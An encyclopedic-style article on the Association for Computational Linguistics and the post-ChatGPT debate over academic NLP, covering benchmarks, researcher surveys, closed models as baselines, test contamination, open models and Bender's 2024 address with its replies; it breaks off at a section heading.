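# The Association for Computational Linguistics and the debate over what NLP research is for after ChatGPT

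## The ACL, and whether academic NLP still mattered after ChatGPT

Natural language processing (NLP) is the study and development of computer methods for handling human language, in tasks such as translation, search and question answering. Its main scholarly society is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). According to *Some Notes on ACL History* (Sparck Jones, 1994), researchers founded the society in 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, with roughly 100 members, and renamed it in 1968. The ACL describes computational linguistics and NLP as two names for one field, but some researchers reserve "computational linguistics" for work on questions about language itself.

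The society publishes two journals, but most NLP research appears at its conferences. These include the annual meeting, also called ACL, as well as EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing) and regional conferences such as NAACL for North America and EACL for Europe. ACL's *Main Conference Papers*, the call for the 2027 meeting, invites ordinary research results as well as negative findings, surveys, new datasets, position papers and failed attempts to reproduce earlier work. Papers not accepted for the main programme can still appear in a companion publication, *Findings*.

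Submissions go through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared peer-review pool that grew out of a 2020 proposal. Authors submit a paper to a review cycle, may revise it for a later one, and then "commit" the reviewed paper to a conference, according to ARR's *A centralized reviewing service for ACL conferences*. An area chair summarizes the reviews in a meta-review. The conference's chairs make the final decision based on the reviews and meta-review, according to ACL's 2026 call, *Main Conference*. The ACL set up ARR to make reviewing faster and more efficient, and the reviewing load is heavy. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) counted 715 people who published at ACL venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022.

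### Benchmarks and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems built by different people. A baseline is an existing system that a paper compares with its new one to show what the new work adds. A typical NLP paper reports the difference between the two systems' scores on a benchmark.

Gururaja and colleagues studied, among other things, how this habit came to dominate the field. They interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023, starting just as ChatGPT came out. They chose people who varied in career stage, research area and affiliation, and asked each to suggest others; 69% worked in academia and the rest in industry. Everyone needed at least three publications to qualify, so beginners and people who had given up on the field are largely missing. The sample also leans heavily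 towards North America.

Older interviewees remembered a small community that judged demonstrations by watching them. Shared datasets such as the Penn Treebank (1993) came later, and in the early 2000s DARPA, the American defence research agency, began to demand yearly scores from the projects it funded. Some interviewees regretted the loss of riskier work. Others thought that common tests had brought people together and cleared out methods that were elegant but performed badly. By 2022 nearly all the interviewees found benchmarks increasingly insufficient, although many still thought them necessary. One said an author's immediate goal had to be "another 2%" and a boldface entry in the results table.

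Benchmarks were also becoming outdated faster. Researchers spent some 20 years improving scores on part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on, while newer benchmarks lasted a few years or even months. Expectations about baselines had risen too. One interviewee said that researchers used to know Google's system was better without having to match it, but now they had to.

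### The worries of 2022

Many of the complaints that people now associate with ChatGPT predate it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022 that asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with about 30 contested statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two ACL publications in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible.

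Of those who took a side, 74% thought that private firms had too much influence on the direction of the field. The split by employer was wide: 82% of academics agreed, against 58% of respondents in industry. Even so, 82% of all respondents expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years. And 30% expected an "NLP winter" within a decade, meaning a fall of at least half in funding and jobs. On several other statements respondents misjudged one another badly:

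| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | about 48% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

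Michael and colleagues also asked whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. The figure was 46% among women and 53% among people who counted themselves part of an underrepresented minority. Several respondents wrote that they would have agreed with a milder wording, so 36% probably understates how many were seriously worried. Others objected to describing AI as making "decisions", since people choose the training data and how the systems are used.

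The survey's sample was skewed. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, few researchers in Asia responded, and many people found the survey through Twitter. But the margins on industry influence and benchmarks are too large for this skew to explain. Most respondents did not expect scaling to improve existing methods as much as it did. Liam Dugan, then a new PhD student at the University of Pennsylvania, read the survey on his phone at his first ACL conference and thought the believers in scaling sounded like "nutcases".

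### What ChatGPT changed

Dugan told that story to Quanta Magazine, which in April 2025 published an oral history based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. For some of them, the shock came before ChatGPT, when OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on his recent students' dissertation topics and concluded that he could redo five years of a student's work in about a month.

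OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week before that year's EMNLP. Iz Beltagy, of the Allen Institute for AI, recalled that many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day, and that someone at the conference asked whether it would be the last one. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that rivals often beat a research group to a particular result, but ChatGPT did this to whole types of research. At EMNLP in Singapore a year later, Dugan walked past poster after poster on prompting and evaluating language models, and felt that the field had turned into AI.

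The only evidence of what happened to students is a handful of such recollections. Callison-Burch said that some PhD students formed support groups. Dugan said that students further along than he was had to change direction sharply, and that nobody he knew left, though some resorted to "quiet quitting". Ray Mooney, at the University of Texas at Austin, had a student who considered dropping out but stayed. In industry, Nazneen Rajani said that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, dismissed some of its research staff and told the rest to build models. Neither interview study counted how many people left NLP or changed their thesis.

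In the same months, NLP researchers received more public attention than ever before. Callison-Burch testified before Congress, and Vukosi Marivate, in Pretoria, lost track of how many tutorials on language models he gave in 2023. People outside the field clearly thought its expertise mattered, even though the value of its research was in doubt.

### The argument for irrelevance

The pessimists' combined argument was that general models beat systems that researchers build for one task, and academics can neither train the best general models nor look inside them, so little is left for academics to do.

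The claim about general models was already largely true in 2023 for tasks with plenty of English text, and it has become truer since. One person interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said text classification was solved in 2020. But when asked what "solved" meant, most interviewees qualified the claim, saying that a dataset could be solved but the problem behind it rarely or never could. The gap between solving a dataset and solving the problem is easiest to see in languages with little written data. *Alligators All Around* (Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) studied translation systems for 122 such languages and found that the systems confuse related words and may, for example, translate "lion" as "alligator". The remedy used a large language model, which is awkward for both sides because the specialised systems had a real fault and a general model helped to fix it.

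Pointing to the current failings of general models was a poor defence of academic NLP. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, reported that the latest GPT models failed when multiplying numbers of three or four digits. She told Quanta Magazine that some people reacted as though she had hurt their baby. Her finding was correct, but leading models have since overcome this weakness.

The claim about access combines two complaints. One is that outsiders cannot inspect the best models. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's code, and researchers argued over whether "API science", experiments on a product they could reach only through the company's service, was science at all. Anna Rogers, an editor-in-chief of ARR, called benchmarking GPT-3 "product testing for free", an objection that led to the dispute over closed models as baselines. The other complaint is cost. Beltagy compared a large model to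 the Large Hadron Collider, something a field must build to advance. In 2024 his institute released a model it had built, OLMo, as a fully open alternative to the commercial models. The institute has more money than most university groups, so OLMo does not show that an ordinary laboratory can train such a model. But an ordinary laboratory can examine OLMo's training data, which for many scientific questions is more useful than having the model with the highest score.

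### The precedent of machine translation

Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) give the fullest reply to the complaint about cost in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, a preprint that became a NAACL paper in June 2024. They argue that NLP had been through this before. In 2005 Franz Och, who had helped invent the methods of statistical machine translation before joining Google, gave an invited talk at an ACL workshop. He showed a bar chart in which accuracy kept rising with the number of words in the training data, up to a system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. One of the paper's four authors was in the room and remembers academics fearing for their grants and students for their dissertations.

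Google's system contained an n-gram model, which estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it. To translate a sentence *x*, a statistical system looked for the sentence *y* that maximised

P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*).

The second factor, the translation model, had to learn from pairs of translated sentences, which are scarce. The first, the language model, could learn from any text in the target language, which was plentiful on the web. Each doubling of that text raised accuracy by about the same amount. Saphra and colleagues note that researchers later found similar curves for modern language models.

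For several years commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English. Academics narrowed the gap by pooling their efforts and sharing open-source tools, and in 2013 a university group won convincingly on modest hardware. Its decisive tool was KenLM, a library that stored and queried n-gram models efficiently enough for ordinary machines to handle very large ones. Neural networks soon replaced this approach. Within about two years they dominated the annual translation contests, and in 2016 Google Translate switched to them. Researchers had been trying neural networks in translation since at least 2006, but the work had attracted little attention.

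From this Saphra and colleagues conclude that "the scale crisis is not a permanent state". They concede that where data is plentiful scale wins, and that a decade of work on adding syntax and meaning to statistical translation left no lasting inventions. Their advice follows from what did last:

- Work on efficiency, because a method that saves computation on a small machine usually does so on a large one.
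- Work where data is the limit. Machine translation remained impossible for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.
- Work on evaluation. The better a system gets, the subtler its remaining errors, and the less an automatic score reveals about them. Human judges are no gold standard either: they rank outputs inconsistently and reward fluent text over accurate text. Better to measure whether people can do something with the output, such as how many corrections a translator has to make.
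- Try methods that suit hardware not yet in general use, since a new kind of chip opened the way for neural networks.

The parallel holds only in part. Universities took eight years to catch up with Google, longer than most doctorates, and their doing so depended on Google easing off. Once each further gain meant doubling the data and the hardware, well-funded groups looked for improvements elsewhere, and universities could close in as computers got cheaper. Saphra and colleagues note that the computation behind language models has been doubling in under a year, much faster than hardware improves. Companies have kept scaling through 2026. Saphra and colleagues give the example of BERT, a 2018 Google model that small laboratories once thought out of reach. It now runs on a laptop, but by the time it did, it was no longer considered the frontier. Any given level of ability does become affordable,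 and in that sense gaps in scale are temporary. But the gap to the best current model has not closed as it did in 2013, and Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that history does not always repeat.

Their advice on evaluation and scarce data survives the objection, because it never depended on catching up.

### What was left to work on

Academics have little left to do only if research consists of beating the best score. Much of NLP did work that way, which is why ChatGPT was such a blow. But 88% of the survey respondents in 2022 already thought the field cared too much about scores. A third, the largest group, expected the most influential advances of the next decade to come from formulating problems and designing tasks, work that does not require the largest computer.

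In *Has It All Been Solved?*, Ignat, Jin and colleagues (2023) tried to identify what other research remained. The 22 authors, all at one University of Michigan laboratory, wrote ideas on sticky notes, sorted them into themes, and ended with 45 research directions in 14 areas. Each direction had to be rich enough for a PhD, affordable for a university, and not directly dependent on a paid service. They wanted the list to stay relevant after the next model release, and they left out the development of language models and tasks on which the models were merely lagging.

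Three years on, the entries based on what models could not do are the most outdated. The Michigan group wrote that language models fell short in numerical and logical reasoning and often made obvious mistakes, but leading models in 2026 carry out long chains of mathematical reasoning. The group also suggested connecting models to calculators, code interpreters and search engines, and companies now release models with these connections. Researchers are no closer to agreeing on whether a model that has memorised a pattern of reasoning is thereby reasoning.

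Other entries are more active research areas than before. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has a workshop, BlackboxNLP, which met for the ninth time at EMNLP in October 2026. Ignat and colleagues asked whose culture models know about, and whether machine-written text would drown out minority voices. A Copenhagen group had seven papers accepted for the same EMNLP, on subjects including the diversity of knowledge in language models and how to probe the models across cultures, according to CopeNLU's *7 Papers to be Presented at EMNLP 2026* (2026). The special theme of the ACL's 2027 meeting is homogenization and "knowledge collapse" in language models.

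Nearly all of this is research on large language models, which the Michigan group had hoped to keep from taking over the field. In *Conference Report*, Klinger (2026) says he wrote nothing about two NLP conferences he attended that year because they held few surprises, with many interesting papers and "a lot of LLM work". Julian Michael, first author of the 2022 survey, told Quanta Magazine that NLP would become irrelevant if it did not adapt, that to some extent this had happened, and that he now works on AI alignment. Rogers was unconcerned because she did not think anyone had solved language.

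McCoy worried about the kind of science that the researchers still in the field were doing. He said that anyone who asks what an AI system can do should study systems whose training data they can see. Most of the field does not, he said, so its members have become "LLM-ologists". Ellie Pavlick, of Brown University and Google DeepMind, acknowledged that she studies language models and defended doing so, because she sees no way to understand language without explaining what these models are doing.

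## Closed models as baselines

By the spring of 2023, NLP researchers submitting papers could expect a reviewer to ask how their system compared with GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 was a closed model. Researchers could send it text through OpenAI's service but could not download it, and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. In April, Rogers responded with *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, a post on the blog Hacking Semantics written with help from nine colleagues. She proposed a rule for reviewers and conference chairs: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

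The rule says only that closed models cannot be "requisite" baselines, so authors could still compare their systems with GPT-4, but reviewers could not penalize them for leaving it out. Rogers feared that every paper would have to include GPT-4, as had been the case with BERT for some years. She also made a much stronger claim, that researchers cannot meaningfully study closed models at all, but the rule does not depend on that claim.

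### Degrees of openness

Rogers calls a model open if anyone can download it, run it offline and share it, even after its maker has withdrawn it. The maker must also distinguish between versions and document the training data for each. Every other model is closed. A model is "reasonably reproducible" if its makers have published enough code, data and detail for someone else to retrain it with roughly the same result, even if that requires a supercomputer. BLOOM, a multilingual model with up to 176 billion parameters, qualifies because its makers released the code and documented the data, although few laboratories could afford to repeat the training.

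Many models now called open fail this test. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, for example, have released model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, without documenting the training data. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) count such a model as open-weight if its maker also describes the architecture and supplies what is needed to run it. It is closed by Rogers's definition. Fully open models such as OLMo, released with their training data and code, meet both standards. Someone with only the weights can rerun an experiment years later, but cannot look up whether the test questions were in the training data.

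### A better model, a new benchmark, an analysis

Rogers went through the common types of NLP paper to show what goes wrong when a closed model is the baseline. If a paper proposes a new training method and reports a higher score than GPT-4's, the method may not be the reason. GPT-4 may already use something similar, and the gap may come from differences in model size, data or settings, or from a lucky random seed. One of the models may also have been trained on the test data. GPT-4's score shows only that some unknown mixture of methods and data can reach that level. Rogers accepted it as an upper bound and a reason to keep working, but not as a point of comparison.

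Testing a closed model can contaminate a new benchmark, because the test items have to be sent to the company that trains the model. A model trained on those items may then score well through memorization. In 2023 OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations by default and could train on them. Authors could opt out, but one colleague who forgot could spoil the benchmark for everyone. From 1 March, OpenAI's policy was not to train on data sent through its API, the interface that programs use. Rogers concluded that a new benchmark could be used only once on any given company's models. She also noted that OpenAI had left BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, out of its GPT-4 report because of contamination, yet reported scores on a writing exam that was wholly contaminated.

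Papers that analyse what a model can do face problems whether the model succeeds or fails. In 2023 ChatGPT could play chess, though badly, which might have been a discovery about language models or might have meant only that the training text contained a lot of chess. If the model fails, the published failures give its maker a list of cases to fix, and the model may have changed by the time the paper appears. Rogers preferred studies that a company could not answer by patching a few outputs, though she did not want researchers to stop examining commercial products for harm.

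Rogers told authors that when ChatGPT plainly beats their system, they should claim an improvement on the best open system instead of the state of the art. This is sound advice for a paper about a training method, but it works less well for claims about what is possible or what someone with a task should use.

Yoav Goldberg's *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (2024) argued that many papers make claims of that sort. It responded to Emily Bender's presidential address to the ACL, which cited Rogers and listed demands for comparisons with closed models among bad research practices. Goldberg, himself an NLP researcher, granted that secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from studying these models. But he said that researchers should not "pretend that they don't exist", and that they often, though not always, need the comparison to convince readers. Science often studies things it cannot observe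 directly by finding more reliable ways to reach a conclusion. Goldberg thought the bad practice was demanding a comparison with a closed model when it was irrelevant to a paper's argument.

He gave no examples, but one would be a team that says a task is beyond current language models and builds a special system for it. If a closed model can do the task, the team is wrong, however that model works. But GPT-4's score doesn't help answer a question such as which of two training sets makes a small model more accurate. Rogers concedes that a closed model can serve as an existence proof, which covers the first case. He and Rogers still disagree about how far anyone can trust a closed model's score, which depends partly on how common contamination and careless testing are.

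### Test contamination and unfair comparisons

In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) measured how much test data researchers had given OpenAI. They found 212 papers from between the release of ChatGPT and early October 2023 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Ninety of these, or 42%, had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. Together, the 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including nearly all the samples in more than half of those datasets. Use of the website fell quickly after OpenAI opened the API in March 2023, but some researchers still used the website in September, often because it was free.

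The total is a rough estimate. When a paper did not report how much of a dataset it used, Balloccu and colleagues generally assumed it used all of it. They could not count unpublished experiments, and when several papers used the same dataset, they counted only the largest leak.

Leaked items can help a model even without the answers, because researchers usually send them with instructions for the task, and training on such text can raise a model's score. The instructions also make the items harder for a company to find and remove. But Balloccu and colleagues showed only what OpenAI could have trained on, and they left the effect on scores to later work. Ehud Reiter (2024), in *data contamination worries*, also distinguished leaked data from compromised experiments, and said he had seen no good figures on the latter. Rogers was right that contamination was a serious risk, but the survey cannot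 show how many published results it distorted.

Of the 212 papers, 101 did not compare ChatGPT with any open model or older method. Another 88 made a comparison but ran the systems on different samples, typically ChatGPT on a random selection and the other systems on the whole benchmark. That leaves at most 23 papers with a like-for-like comparison. Peer review made little difference, as 43% of the reviewed papers lacked a comparison, against 50% of the preprints. Many authors tested ChatGPT on only 10 to 50 examples. Balloccu and colleagues calculated that with 10 examples marked right or wrong, a difference between two systems has to exceed 30 percentage points to be statistically significant.

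Researchers could have avoided most of these problems even though the models were closed, since anyone who can send 50 questions to ChatGPT can run the rival system on the same 50. The survey is a good reason to distrust many comparisons from ChatGPT's first year. It is a weaker reason to give up on closed models as baselines, although Balloccu and colleagues urged researchers to use open models where they could.

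### A baseline that changes

A fair comparison on clean data can still go out of date if the company changes its model. In the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. For one task, they asked 500 questions about whether a number, such as 17,077, is prime, and told the models to reason step by step.

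| Model | Correct, March 2023 | Correct, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% | 86.8% |

In March GPT-4 easily beat GPT-3.5, but three months later GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. GPT-4's average answer had shrunk from 821 characters to about four because it no longer wrote out any reasoning.

Many people took the result as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, disagreed. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30 to rule out an easy shortcut. The March version of GPT-4 labeled nearly every number prime, and the June version labeled nearly every number composite. Even when the March version appeared to reason, it listed the possible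 divisors and rejected them all without doing the divisions.

A little algebra shows how this produces such a dramatic table. Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability *p*. On a test made up only of primes it will score *p*, and on composites 1 − *p*. On an even mixture of the two it will score

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½,

whatever *p* is. If *p* drops from 0.976 to 0.024, the score collapses on a test of primes and stays where it was on a balanced one.

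Narayanan and Kapoor explained the change by separating capability from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which takes months and happens once per model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, shapes how the model responds, and companies do it regularly. They thought fine-tuning had changed the models' habit of guessing, and they found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability. The paper's result for programming has a similar explanation. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version put formatting marks around its code.

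This correction does not make GPT-4 a safer baseline. Knowing that the model's underlying ability is unchanged does little to help a researcher who has published a score of 97.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves said the episode showed how hard it is to do reproducible research on such services. They could correct the record only because OpenAI still offered both versions in the summer of 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can now repeat that half of the test.

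Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. One product name can cover several different systems. OpenAI offered three dated versions of GPT-4o, and in 2025 researchers were still reporting large differences between versions of the "same" model. A company could solve most of the problem by letting users choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did. Researchers can keep their own copy of an open-weight model.

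### What closed models can still show

Even with a stable version of ChatGPT, a researcher would not know what is being tested. ChatGPT is a product built around one or more language models, and it may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or other tools before the user sees an answer. If it gets a sum right, either the language model or a calculator may have done the arithmetic. Researchers can still evaluate the product as a whole, but they cannot tell which part of it produced the right answer. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

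Their remaining objection, the information restriction problem, is that closed models generally return only text. Many experiments need the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. In one such experiment, Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. The researcher checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water", though neither may be its top choice. Asking a chatbot which word makes more sense also tests how well it answers questions, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

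Michaelov and colleagues then ask which research aims each kind of model can serve:

| Research aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
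| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

They add that closed products are often the right choice for studying how AI affects its users, since those are the products people use.

The top row covers the comparison Goldberg most needs. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed model's score as an upper baseline, though an unstable one, much as translation researchers have long used Google Translate. They agree with Rogers about ordinary comparisons between models, and warn against choosing a closed model just because its reported scores are higher.

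The right-hand column is more favorable than Rogers's own assessment would be. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that unknown overlap between training and test data can badly distort results for open-weight models too, and having the weights does not reveal the overlap. On an old public benchmark, an open-weight model with undisclosed training data is little better than GPT-4 in this respect. Its one advantage is that a downloaded copy does not change, so test items written after its release cannot have been in its training data.

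For many other kinds of research the weights are indispensable. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, went through some 550 papers that mentioned open models for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They found 258 in which researchers needed the weights, or 242 if papers on several families of models count once. They also examined 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted what researchers did into eight types of use:

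- Five types require the weights: continuing a model's pretraining, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying it, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware.
- Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals mostly require them, because companies allow only limited versions of either.
- Prompting, which means giving a model input and studying the output, does not require them. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing else.

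Miller and colleagues chose well-cited papers to find out how varied the uses were, so their counts do not measure each use's share of all research. Still, the uses varied widely, and most of the models' makers did not document the training data. Rogers would class those models as closed, so her definition is too strict for much useful research, even if contamination justifies it for benchmark scores. The CSET findings do not settle the argument about baselines, because researchers can compare scores by prompting alone.

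### What reviewers may ask for

ACL Rolling Review, which the ACL conferences use, now gives its reviewers a list of common but doubtful criticisms. Item H14 is that the authors should have compared their work with a closed model. Reviewers may ask for this only if the comparison "directly bears on the claim the authors are making". ACL Rolling Review warns of test contamination and the general lack of information about closed models. It also rejects the assumption that scientific questions are worth asking only of the "best" models.

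Those reasons are Rogers's, but the test is close to Goldberg's. Under Rogers's rule a reviewer could never require a comparison with GPT-4, whereas H14 allows it if the authors claim, for instance, that their system is the best available for a task. Authors who show only that a new method improves an open model can refuse. Michaelov and colleagues overstate the guideline when they describe ARR as telling reviewers not to ask for closed baselines.

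H14 most likely dates from October 2024, two months after Bender's address and Goldberg's reply. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog* lists a major update to the reviewer guidelines that month, which Rogers, now one of ARR's editors-in-chief, helped to lead. On 21 October she also revised the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, which point chairs to "new instructions" on requests for comparisons with closed models. So Rogers, who wrote the stricter rule, also worked on the guidelines that adopted the weaker one.

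Since the same month, authors have been able to report an improper request for a closed comparison under issue code I10. The area chair judges the report and takes it into account in the meta-review. ARR also asks area chairs to look out for such requests and have reviewers correct them. In March 2026, ARR began trying out Revas, an optional tool that identifies common problems in reviews. A count of I10 reports would not show how often reviewers break H14, because I10 also covers demands for other extra experiments.

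## The 2024 open-science theme and the dispute over what the ACL is for

Each year the organizers of the ACL's main meeting choose a special theme, with its own track of papers. For the 2024 meeting, held in Bangkok in August, they chose "Open science, open data, and open models for reproducible NLP research". ACL's *Call for Main Conference Papers* said that companies' secrecy about their models made it hard to reproduce earlier work or compare new methods fairly. These reasons were close to Rogers's objections to closed baselines. The organizers wanted to promote open models as an alternative.

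They invited datasets, software, evaluation methods and well-documented models, along with position papers and surveys. They also suggested questions, such as how to reward people for building good open datasets, which parts of a release make it useful to science, and what risks come with releasing models and with not releasing them.

The open-science track drew 55 submissions, according to the program chairs of ACL 2024. They accepted 22 for the main programme and 16 for Findings, a combined rate of 69%, compared with 43% for the whole meeting. The track received only about 1% of the 4,407 papers considered, but the 2026 theme, explainability, drew a similar share, and developers of open models could also submit to the ordinary tracks.

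Open projects won several awards. *OLMo* (2024) was named Best Theme Paper. Ai2 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI, reported Best Resource Paper awards for Dolma, the text collection behind OLMo, and for AppWorld, a benchmark for coding agents. EHU's *Best Resource Paper Awards at the 62nd Annual Meeting* also lists Latxa, a language model for Basque. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) won a Best Paper award for *Aya Model*, which describes a multilingual model that anyone can download. These projects were not equally open. Latxa's developers built it by further training Llama 2, a Meta model with undisclosed training data, on Basque text.

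### How far open models trail

Researchers who choose an open-weight model over the best closed one give up a few months of progress. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

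Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The difference in scores was similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months, so the gap does not seem to be closing, although Saphra and colleagues expected gaps in scale to be temporary.

The lag is longer on some tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), Lee and Barry found a lag of six to seven months in computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. If public tests have influenced the training of open models more than that of closed ones, the headline figures understate the lag.

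All these figures are for open-weight models. Fully open models must be at least as far behind, since they are all open-weight too, and they are probably much further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires of open-source AI. A model four months behind the best is good enough for most research on how language models work, but researchers who need to know what a model was trained on usually have to use a weaker one.

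### Bender's address

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave a presidential address called "ACL Is Not an AI Conference" at the Bangkok meeting on 14 August 2024. She used "AI" to mean a field of research and commerce concerned with how to build "thinking machines" that match or surpass people, and how to automate science and art. She distinguished this from machine learning, which she said gives NLP many useful techniques. She said people in the AI field claim that superhuman AI is inevitable and that machine-generated text can replace teachers, doctors and lawyers. She associated the field with venture capital, billionaires, the racist history of intelligence testing and "TESCREAL", an acronym that two critics coined for a group of futurist ideologies.

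NLP, by contrast, asks how languages differ, how to build tools for tasks such as transcription and translation, how to evaluate them, and how they interact with existing systems of power. Bender accepted that AI needs language processing, but denied that AI was the only goal of language processing. She blamed the pursuit of AI for four bad research practices:

- using benchmarks to support claims they cannot support
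- demanding comparisons with closed models
- collecting datasets too large to manage, so that researchers cannot be sure any test data is new to the model
- exploitative development, for which she cited work on energy use and on the treatment of data workers

She also blamed it for bad reviewing. She said reviewers dismissed papers as uninteresting for not using large language models, or for not using the largest ones. She said they also dismissed detailed work on a single language and papers that made only carefully limited claims.

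Her slides contain no figures on how often this happens. Some of the habits, such as the emphasis on benchmark scores that Gururaja and colleagues studied, are older than the excitement about AI. Reviewers also accepted some of the work she wanted to protect. Her slides end with eight papers from the meeting that had "nothing to do with 'AI'". Four were in the student workshop and only two in the main programme, but one of those two, a benchmark for dialects, won an award, according to the Allen School's *A way with words and trillions of tokens* (2024).

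Bender agreed with the theme's organizers about openness, but she set a stricter standard. She argued that scientists build on earlier research, that this "requires open science", and that released weights are not enough. Without the training data, for example, nobody can show that an ability "emerged" in a model, since the model may have seen examples of it. She is right about emergence, but her argument goes too far as a claim about all research, since researchers built Latxa, an award-winning model, on Llama 2 without knowing what was in Llama 2's training data.

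### Goldberg's and Mortensen's replies

Goldberg agreed with the title of the address in the same reply in which he defended comparisons with closed models. He wrote that the ACL is an NLP body, and that NLP and AI overlap but neither contains the other. But he also denied that the ACL was a computational linguistics body, despite its name, using the term in its narrower sense of research on questions about language itself. He said that such papers would struggle to get into the ACL's conferences, and that their authors would feel lonely there and had their own venue, the Society for Computation in Linguistics.

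His main objection was that Bender had attacked a straw man, since few AI academics hold the views she described and even ICML and ICLR would not be AI conferences by her definition. He also thought her idea of language was too narrow. When NLP researchers turned to reasoning, he at first thought this was no longer about language, but he changed his mind because people reason in language and understanding what someone means takes reasoning. Bender had listed curing cancer and automating science among AI's ambitions, and he thought these were good aims to which NLP could contribute.

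Goldberg is right that her definition fits few academics. It combines research questions with salesmen's claims and investors' interests, so someone who studies reasoning in language models seems to share responsibility for all three. But he misread her list of eight papers. He suspected that by "AI" she now meant either large language models or machine learning. She cannot have meant machine learning, because one of the papers is about fine-tuning speech recognition models for Mvskoke, a Native American language.

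David Mortensen, a computational linguist and co-author of one of Bender's eight papers, replied to both in *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*, on the blog of his research group, ChangeLing Lab. He called "AI" a marketing term that has covered everything from hand-written grammars to neural networks, and said a conference could no more be about AI than about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. He considered linguistics, NLP and machine learning real fields, and said all three belonged at the ACL.

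Mortensen confirmed part of Bender's complaint about reviewing. Younger reviewers, he said, often fault papers on linguistic questions for lacking a new technique. One gave a paper of his a very low score because its machine-learning methods were well known, overlooking that those methods had settled a question about the languages. Another reviewer attacked the same paper for ignoring linguistic theory. The area chair didn't formally overrule either reviewer but wrote a balanced summary, and Mortensen had seen this happen in many other cases. The first reviewer wanted technical novelty, which is different from wanting a thinking machine, so Bender may have described a real problem but blamed the wrong cause.

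Mortensen's career is also evidence against Goldberg's claim that computational linguists have no place at the ACL. His group won a Best Paper award at the 2024 meeting for work on reconstructing the ancestors of related languages. He proposed renaming the ACL the Association for Computing and Language, which would keep the initials.

### Four papers

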